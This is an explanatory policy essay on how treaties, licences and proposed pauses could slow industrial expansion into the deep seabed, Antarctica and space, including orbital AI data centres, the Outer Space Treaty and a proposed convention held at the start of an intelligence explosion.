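Miners had good commercial reasons to stay away from both places. The United Nations noted in 1982 that seabed mining might cost more than some mining on land, so there might be no rush to begin. The United States provides a partial test of whether cost or the treaty mattered more, because it never joined the convention and has had its own licensing law since 1980. It issued exploration licences in the 1980s, but no American company has ever mined the international seabed commercially. This suggests that cost was the main obstacle to seabed mining for the first few decades. The evidence isn't conclusive, because banks may have been unwilling to finance a mine whose ownership other countries disputed.

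A sale in November 2026 avoids some of that problem because it concerned the United States' own waters. *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026) reports that a company bid $6 million, or 19 cents an acre, for access to 31.5 million acres of seabed. The lease covers only exploration, but investors who expected large profits would probably have paid more.

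The law seems to matter more now. Many of the Authority's contractors are spending much less on exploration than they had planned, and they blame the lack of a mining code. Contractors have an obvious reason to blame the regulator, but investors also evidently think permission is worth a good deal, since The Metals Company's share price rose 13% on the morning it announced the expected date of the American decision.

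Economics explains even more of the delay in Antarctica. Geologists have found coal and iron ore there, but ice about two kilometres thick covers most of the rock, and no company has shown that it could mine at a profit. The mining ban has held for nearly 30 years, but nobody was ready to mine in that time. The ban has probably also discouraged companies from looking for deposits, which makes it easier to keep.

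Neither case therefore shows that a treaty can hold back a profitable industry. Cheap robots would lower the cost of working in deep water or extreme cold, and booming demand would raise metal prices. The commercial obstacles could disappear within a few years, leaving only the legal ones. Binder finds that mining is only a small part of what an automated economy needs and there is plenty of ore on land, so keeping these two frontiers closed would not slow an industrial explosion much at first.

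### Ceilings, licences and bans on a new frontier

A production ceiling would let a new frontier open gradually and could give every country a share. But the seabed ceiling was generous to miners, and powerful countries rejected it even before the industry existed. They might accept a ceiling more readily if other countries could not later tighten it without their consent, though this restriction would also make the ceiling less useful.

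A licensing body can delay an industry by taking a long time to agree on rules. But its exploration contracts encourage companies to spend money surveying for minerals, which gives those companies an interest in ending the delay. When the United States decided that seabed metals were strategically important, one of these companies had already mapped deposits. The International Seabed Authority can end a company's contract, but it has no means of stopping an American ship from mining.

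Its members could go further and refuse to refine or buy metal mined outside the system, since Article 137 of the convention bars them from recognising rights to seabed minerals acquired that way. Campaigners have also suggested a blacklist of companies. Such measures would resemble the Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-members, but they would be less effective if the United States could refine and use the metal itself. In July members couldn't even agree to ask the Seabed Disputes Chamber for its opinion on mining outside the convention.

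The Antarctic ban is the hardest of the three to remove lawfully, since each of 26 countries can block a change. It was also easy to adopt, because in 1991 no company had a mine to close or a contract to defend. A similar ban elsewhere would be easiest to agree on before exploration started. A powerful state could still ignore such a ban and face little more than protests and a court case, although in Antarctica it would also reopen the dispute over who owns the land. Leaving lawfully takes five years, which is a very long time in an economy that doubles every year, so the wait might even encourage a country to break the rules.

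## Space resources: treaties, licences and proposals for delay

Space has the most untapped resources and the weakest limits on using them. The main space powers have agreed to ban mining in Antarctica but not in space. Nor have they agreed to seek an international authority's permission to mine in space, as most countries do for the deep seabed. One American company already has a licence to put up to a million data centres in orbit.

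### What industry could gain by leaving Earth

A solar panel in an orbit that avoids the Earth's shadow continuously receives about 1,361 watts of sunlight per square metre, compared with an average of about 250 in a bright desert. A data centre in orbit needs no land, grid connection or air permit, and it radiates its heat into space, so it could escape most of the limits that governments can impose on the ground.

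Earth catches about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. An economy that doubled its energy use every year would take 13 years to match all the sunlight that reaches Earth, and waste heat would become a serious problem well before that. In space, it could keep doubling for another 31 years before it needed the Sun's whole output.

Materials matter less at first because, according to Binder, Earth has plenty of ore. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* looks at the longer run and notes that asteroids, moons and other planets hold far more of the materials that are scarce here. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about who gets them. They give the example of Russia, which used better military technology to expand its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900 and is still powerful largely because of that land. A country or company that reached the asteroids first could gain a similar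 advantage without attacking anyone or making anyone else poorer.

### Plans for data centres in orbit

On 30 January 2026 SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites to use radio, for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centres. The system, called Starmind, would "accommodate the explosive growth of data demands driven by AI", according to the application quoted by Fortune (2026). The European Space Agency counted 16,910 satellites in orbit at the time, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Seeks FCC Approval For One Million Satellites in Space* (2026).

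The FCC approved Starmind, SpaceX's orbital data centre project, on 25 November. SpaceX must launch one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040 (Smith, *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*, 2026). The company had asked for an exemption from such deadlines (FCC, *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers*, 2026), which the FCC sets so that nobody can hold on to frequencies that others want. These deadlines work against a government trying to slow industry in space, because they reward companies for building quickly.

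SpaceX's data centre satellites would be 70–75 metres across and fly between 500 and 1,002 kilometres up, according to Szondy's *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (2026). GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026) reports that SpaceX still has to submit a plan for dealing with dead satellites above 600 kilometres, a requirement that affects four of the six altitude bands.

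The Secure World Foundation, which studies space policy, asked the FCC to consider pollution from launches and from satellites burning up in the atmosphere. Astronomers warned that the satellites would spoil the night sky. The FCC ruled that effects on the environment and astronomy were outside its jurisdiction. It would presumably say the same about an objection that the world was adding computing power too fast, so Congress would have to authorize the FCC or another agency to consider such objections.

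Smith reports that the foundation has found nine companies with plans for orbital data centres, five of them American. Blue Origin has applied to launch 51,600 satellites, and Google plans to launch two test satellites carrying its AI chips by early 2027, according to The Next Web. In May 2025 a Chinese company launched the first 12 of a planned 2,800 computing satellites.

If each Starmind satellite ran 100 kilowatts of chips, an illustrative figure, a million of them would use about 876 TWh a year, nearly twice what all the world's data centres used in 2025.

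### When orbit could compete on cost

SpaceX (2026) said in its share prospectus that it expected to begin launching computing satellites as early as 2028. It also plans a "lunar mass driver", an electromagnetic launcher that would throw cargo off the Moon without rockets. According to Reuters, SpaceX warned in an earlier version of the prospectus that orbital computing and lunar industry "may not achieve commercial viability". American law requires companies to list such risks, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely failure is.

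Google's researchers think launch prices may fall below $200 a kilogram by the mid-2030s, at which point launching a data centre would cost about as much as powering one on the ground, The Next Web reports. A $70 million launch that carries 23 tonnes, roughly what a Falcon 9 can lift, costs about $3,000 a kilogram.

Depending on the launch price, putting a computing satellite in orbit can cost more or less than powering the same computing on the ground. If a satellite weighs 10 kilograms for each kilowatt of computing and lasts five years, launching it at $3,000 a kilogram costs $6,000 per kilowatt for each year of use. At $200 a kilogram, it costs $400. Ground electricity at seven cents a kilowatt-hour costs about $610 per kilowatt each year. These figures leave out the cost of building the satellite, which would also be hard to repair. Cooling would take no water, but the satellite would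 need large radiators because there is no air to carry heat away.

Electricity, though, is a small part of the cost of AI. At the H100 price that MIRI's team gives, the chips cost about $4,400 per kilowatt per year when spread over five years. If launch prices fell only to $1,000 a kilogram, moving to orbit would raise the combined cost of chips and power by a little more than a quarter. A company with no other way to power its chips might be willing to pay that. Strict limits on ground-based data centres could therefore bring orbital ones forward by several years.

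### What the Outer Space Treaty forbids

The basic law is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which has more than 110 members, including the United States, Russia and China. Under Article I, every country is free to explore and use space. Article II says that space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, is "not subject to national appropriation by claim of sovereignty", by use or occupation, or by any other means.

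Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty is more useful for slowing industry. It makes governments responsible for their companies' activities in space and requires them to authorise and continually supervise those activities. A company therefore can't lawfully mine an asteroid without a government's approval, and other governments know whom to complain to. But the treaty doesn't limit how much a government may approve.

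The Outer Space Treaty has no inspectorate or penalties. Article XII lets members visit one another's bases on the Moon and other celestial bodies, with reasonable notice and on a reciprocal basis, but it doesn't cover satellites. A member can also leave with a year's notice, and a fast-growing space industry could double in size during that year.

The Moon Agreement of 1979 went much further. It declared the resources of the Moon and other bodies in the Solar System the common heritage of mankind, the principle that also governs the deep seabed. Its members promised to set up an international regime for mining once mining was about to become feasible. Only 17 countries belong, and none of them can launch people into space. Saudi Arabia left in 2024, less than two years after joining a rival American-led arrangement.

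### Does mining count as appropriation?

In 2015 Congress gave American companies the right to own and sell resources they extract in space, while stating that the United States was not claiming sovereignty over any celestial body. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed similar laws. In 2020 NASA agreed to pay one company $1 for a scoop of lunar soil, partly to establish that such a sale was legal.

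Saudi Arabia joined the rival arrangement, the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles that the United States and seven other countries signed in 2020. About 60 countries, not including China or Russia, had signed by early 2026. According to the Accords, extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". They also provide for "safety zones" around a site, where other operators should give notice before they begin work. Critics fear that a company could use a safety zone to keep rivals away from the best ground.

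Supporters of space mining compare it to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns the fish it catches even though nobody owns the water. The United States and the Soviet Union both brought home lunar samples and treated them as property, and Sotheby's sold some of the Soviet ones in 1993. The Moon Agreement bars ownership only of resources "in place", which suggests that extracted ones might be owned.

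Opponents reply that the Outer Space Treaty forbids appropriation by use, and that a country can't give its companies rights it doesn't have. Unlike fish stocks, ice mined from a lunar crater isn't replenished. If a company owns whatever it removes, it could also come to own a whole small asteroid by mining all of it, without anyone ever claiming the asteroid.

Supporters of space mining seem to be winning the legal argument, since the countries best able to mine increasingly act as if extraction is legal and nobody has taken them to court. But the comparison with fishing doesn't suit people who want no limits, because governments responded to industrial fleets with quotas. The case for owning a few kilograms of moon rock is also much stronger than the case for taking a large share of the Solar System. Neither side's interpretation specifies how fast anyone may mine.

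### Draft principles due in 2027

A working group of the UN's space committee is trying to settle some of these questions. Governments set it up in 2021 with a five-year plan that runs from 2022 to 2027. Its chair and vice-chair circulated draft principles in 2025 on topics such as peaceful use, environmental protection and information sharing. After the group finishes, the committee could send the principles to the General Assembly.

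The principles would not be binding, and a cap on space industry has little chance of being included because the committee normally works by consensus. The timing still matters, because an agreement that simply permits mining could last for decades, and companies would come to depend on it. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected countries to reach major new agreements on space by about 2027, and pointed out that the last significant one had lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged.

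### Bans, approvals, norms and if-then rules

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest several ways to prevent a race for resources beyond Earth. The simplest is a ban, perhaps temporary, on owning or using those resources. Sunlight is one of them, so a ban on using all of them would outlaw ordinary solar-powered satellites. A workable ban would have to name particular activities, such as mining or manufacturing above a certain scale. Four countries would also have to suspend the ownership rights they have promised companies.

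Governments could instead require UN approval for each project, partly because the process would be slow. But in the Security Council, the United States or China could veto any project that helped the other. If the General Assembly decided by majority vote, both would have to trust countries with no space industry. Neither power has accepted such a system for AI chips, which are worth far more today than anything in space.

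A norm, a widely accepted standard of behaviour with no legal force, is much easier to get than a treaty. In 2022 the United States promised not to test missiles that destroy satellites, and 155 countries supported the idea in a UN vote that December, but Russia and China voted against it. A norm against grabbing space resources might likewise attract mostly countries that are unable to take them.

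The most promising option is an "if-then" rule, which countries would agree to now but which would take effect only after a specified event. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest using either the start of an intelligence explosion or the space economy's growth to 1% of the size of Earth's as the trigger. The rule might then limit the number of objects in orbit or the use of resources elsewhere in the Solar System. Signing would give some protection to governments that take explosive growth seriously, without requiring those that think it is science fiction to give anything up.

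The 1% trigger needs a careful definition. The Space Foundation put the space economy at $613 billion in 2024. That is already more than half a percent of world output, but it consists largely of satellite television, navigation equipment, government budgets and the like. If negotiators used this measure, an ordinary boom in satellite services could trigger the rule before anyone had built a factory in space. A better measure would be what machines beyond Earth produce, or the power they use.

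Suppose industry in space starts at 0.01% of the size of Earth's, and the ratio doubles every year. It would reach 1% in less than seven years and 100% in less than seven more. If the ratio doubled every six months, governments would have just over three years between the 1% trigger and parity. That is enough time to apply existing rules but probably too little to negotiate new ones, since negotiating the Law of the Sea took nine years. Official statistics often arrive months late, so governments would also need a faster measure, such as telescope observations of the heat that machines give off.

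A separate rule for missions beyond the Solar System may be the easiest to adopt. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest requiring broad international consent for them, because whoever settles another star system first might be able to defend it indefinitely. No company's business plan depends on such a mission, so few people would have a reason to object.

### A one-month pause and a convention

MacAskill has also proposed a procedure for the other trigger, the start of an intelligence explosion. The United States would promise in advance to stop developing its most advanced AI for one month once the explosion began, and would use that month to host a convention to draft treaties on everything that explosive growth made urgent.

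A panel of experts would use tests of AI ability, AI investment figures and economic statistics to decide when to start. The right moment would be before AI could threaten to take over or any country had become far stronger than the rest, but late enough for politicians to see what was coming and for delegates to use very capable AI as an adviser. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests one possible marker, the point when AI has automated half the work of machine learning researchers.

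Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not, for example, steal AI models. MacAskill compares this to the founding of the United Nations, where membership was partly a reward for joining the Allies and the United States wrote most of the charter. He expects the United States would still have the final say, because it would be harder to get the US government to approve a plan that gave other countries more power.

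Delegates would discuss energy use and space resources together. They might restrict energy as an indirect way to slow AI. They would also discuss who may collect sunlight on the oceans, use solar power in space, or take deuterium, a fuel for nuclear fusion, out of seawater. Combining these subjects makes sense because a limit on Earth alone would push industry into orbit. MacAskill adds that they will become urgent at about the same time and that separate treaties might conflict.

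MacAskill argues that the leading country would have reasons to pause, contrary to the most obvious objection. A pause would make rivals less likely to steal its models, cut off its supplies or attack it, and its political leaders would want to avoid an upheaval that could remove them from power. He adds that the United States would lose little by pausing for a month if it was more than a month ahead, but concedes that the plan might fail if it wasn't.

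Another objection is that the United States would soon be powerful enough to ignore the treaties, which would make them worthless. He answers that it might choose to comply, or that the convention could put further AI development under joint international control. The second answer is much stronger but would require the biggest concession. He admits that the League of Nations and the UN turned out to be fairly weak, and places more hope in narrower agreements such as the Montreal Protocol.

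The plan also depends on how fast AI advances. If AI went from ordinary to overwhelming within days, the delegates would arrive too late, and if it took decades, normal diplomacy would be enough. MacAskill's best guess is months or a few years. One reader worried that everyone might wait for an explosion that never came, or that the panel might declare one when AI had only passed a test. The panel would have to work with evidence like METR's from Anthropic, which left the size of the speed-up very uncertain.

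MacAskill thinks the best alternative to waiting is to write the rules now. He prefers to wait because people will know more later and have better AI to help them, but he expects a planned convention to encourage people to draft rules in advance, as often happens with national constitutions. That preparation seems essential. The UN working group has given itself five years to write non-binding principles on space mining alone, so a one-month convention could realistically do little more than choose between finished drafts.

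Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) describes a slower convention, with a first round lasting a year and 1,000 participants drawn from countries in proportion to population. It also suggests a norm against a "first strike", under which no country should start an intelligence explosion unless another already has or most countries agree. Its third idea is a global speed limit of about five times the 2023 growth rate. World output grew by roughly 3% that year, so the limit would be about 15% a year, or one doubling every five years. This is far stricter than AI 2040 Plan A's limit of one doubling a year, and it would apply to growth in space without anyone having to define a space resource.

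### Launches, radio and ground stations

For now, limits on space industry would be easy to check. Missile-warning satellites detect the heat of a rocket launch, and radar tracks large objects in orbit. Very few organisations can launch much, and SpaceX alone has accounted for more than 80% of the mass launched into orbit worldwide each year since 2023, according to its prospectus. Its position in launch is rather like ASML's in lithography, except that SpaceX also wants to be the largest user of its own launches.

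An American company needs a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration to launch from anywhere in the world. The agency can refuse a payload that would conflict with America's international obligations, so it could enforce a treaty limit without much new law. Without a treaty, its powers are less clear, and no American agency has an obvious duty to supervise a mine or factory in space.

The FCC has already used licences to limit how many satellites a company may operate. In January 2026 it raised the limit on SpaceX's second-generation Starlink satellites to 15,000 and put off a decision on the rest of SpaceX's request. A regulator could approve orbital data centres in the same way, a few thousand at a time.

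Radio licences can also control when a satellite communicates. Reflect Orbital wants to shine sunlight onto the ground with mirrors in space, and its licence allows its first satellite to transmit only while it is in view of listed ground stations, according to the FCC. Starmind would be harder to control this way because its satellites would communicate mainly by laser, which needs no radio licence, and pass their data through Starlink to stations on the ground. Governments can still refuse to license those stations, and an orbital data centre earns nothing if it can't send answers to its customers. Threatening to refuse a licence would be useless, though, against a data centre that directs machines in space.

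A company might also launch from a more permissive country. In 2018 the American start-up Swarm Technologies put four tiny satellites into orbit on an Indian rocket after the FCC had refused to license them. Swarm paid a $900,000 penalty, but the satellites stayed in orbit, and the next year the FCC licensed it to launch 150 more. A penalty of that size would not deter a company with billions at stake. The threat of losing all future licences might, unless the company had become too important for its government to carry out the threat.

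For orbital data centres, limits on chips may work better than limits on launches. Every chip would come from a factory on Earth, so a cap on production would also cover chips used in orbit. But inspectors couldn't visit a data centre in orbit to see what it was computing. MIRI's draft treaty would require large clusters to stay in facilities that inspectors can monitor, which in practice might mean banning them from space. Under Plan A, governments could try to rely on remote off switches, but they would have to trust the switches without seeing the hardware again.

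Either limit would take effect fairly quickly because satellites wear out. If each Starmind satellite weighed a tonne and lasted five years, SpaceX would have to launch 200,000 tonnes a year just to keep a million working. If a government stopped those launches, the system would shrink by a fifth of its original size each year.

### Factories that can copy themselves

A limit on launches would become less effective once factories in space could build copies of themselves. Suppose a treaty lets a country launch 10,000 tonnes of equipment a year. After ten years of using its full allowance, the country has 100,000 tonnes in space. If it instead sends one 1,000-tonne factory to the Moon, it uses only a tenth of one year's allowance. If that factory doubles in mass every year using local rock, the country has more than a million tonnes after ten years.

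No factory can do this yet, and the first that can would probably need many parts from Earth. The table shows how the means of control would change as factories needed fewer of these parts.

| Stage | Supplies from Earth | Best means of control |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres in orbit | Everything | Chip quotas, launch licences, ground stations |
| Mines with imported machines | Machines and spare parts | Launch licences |
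| Factories that make most of their own parts | Chips and a few precise components | Chip quotas and cargo inspections |
| Factories that make everything | Possibly nothing | Visits, cyberattack or force |

Chips would probably be among the last things a lunar factory could make, for the same reasons that China still can't replace ASML's machines. They are also light. If chips made up a thousandth of a factory's mass, one 100-tonne cargo would supply 100,000 tonnes of factory. Governments would have to inspect cargoes for chips, because weighing the cargoes would show very little.

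A treaty should therefore restrict self-copying factories before anyone launches the first one. Inspectors could examine large payloads on the ground, and the treaty could require every factory to depend on some part that only Earth supplies. Designers could try to remove that dependence later, possibly just by sending new software, so treaty members would also need a right to visit the factories. The Outer Space Treaty's provision for visits to lunar bases is a useful start, but inspectors might take longer to reach a factory than it needs to double.

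Force would be a poor last resort in orbit because destroying a few satellites could scatter enough debris to damage other satellites, including the attacker's own. Attacking a factory on the Moon would avoid that problem, but it would require weapons that can reach the Moon, and other countries might fear those weapons more than the factory.

### What a delay would cost

Delaying industry's move into space by a few years would do very little harm at the beginning of an industrial explosion, when companies would still have unused land, ore and sunlight on Earth. If energy use doubled every year, however, within about seven years waste heat could give them a strong reason to move industry off the planet. Keeping it on Earth after that would mean either a hotter climate or much slower growth.

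A limit on space industry appeals to people who want slower growth because a cap on heat or energy use on Earth would do little if companies could expand in orbit. On its own, the space limit would have little effect while Earth still had room for industry to grow. Together, the two could hold back the later doublings, though neither would slow the first few.

Delay would have other drawbacks. It would postpone orbital solar power, which could reduce pollution on Earth, and asteroid mining, which would spare some landscapes. A long moratorium might also protect today's mining and energy companies from competition. But the loss to the very distant future would be tiny. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that the part of the universe humanity could ever reach shrinks by only about one part in five billion each year.

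### If the leader ignores the rule

The strongest argument for agreeing early is that nobody knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China would both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resources after superintelligence to a 20% chance of getting everything. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to share. In space, however, the United States already looks like the likely winner because it has SpaceX, and Washington would see a limit on launches as a limit on America. When the FCC's chairman announced the Starmind decision, he said such systems would "extend America's lead in Super Intelligence".

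An agreement on shares might therefore be easier to reach than a ban. The United States could keep building but promise other countries a set share of the proceeds, perhaps one that rose as the industry grew. Forethought thinks even an unenforceable promise, such as an act of Congress that set a default way to divide future resources, would have some value. Such a promise would not slow growth, but it would give other countries less reason to start a race of their own.

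If a leading country broke a clear rule, other countries would have some time to respond. A space industry that began very small would take years to rival Earth's even if it doubled annually, and its heat and traffic would be visible for most of that time. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that other countries would be more willing to intervene if the seizure of resources was plainly illegal, and that they would have to do so while they still could. In the early years they could refuse to supply chips, ground stations or components. Those measures would hurt a small country badly but the United States much less, since it could launch its own equipment and might by then make its own chips.
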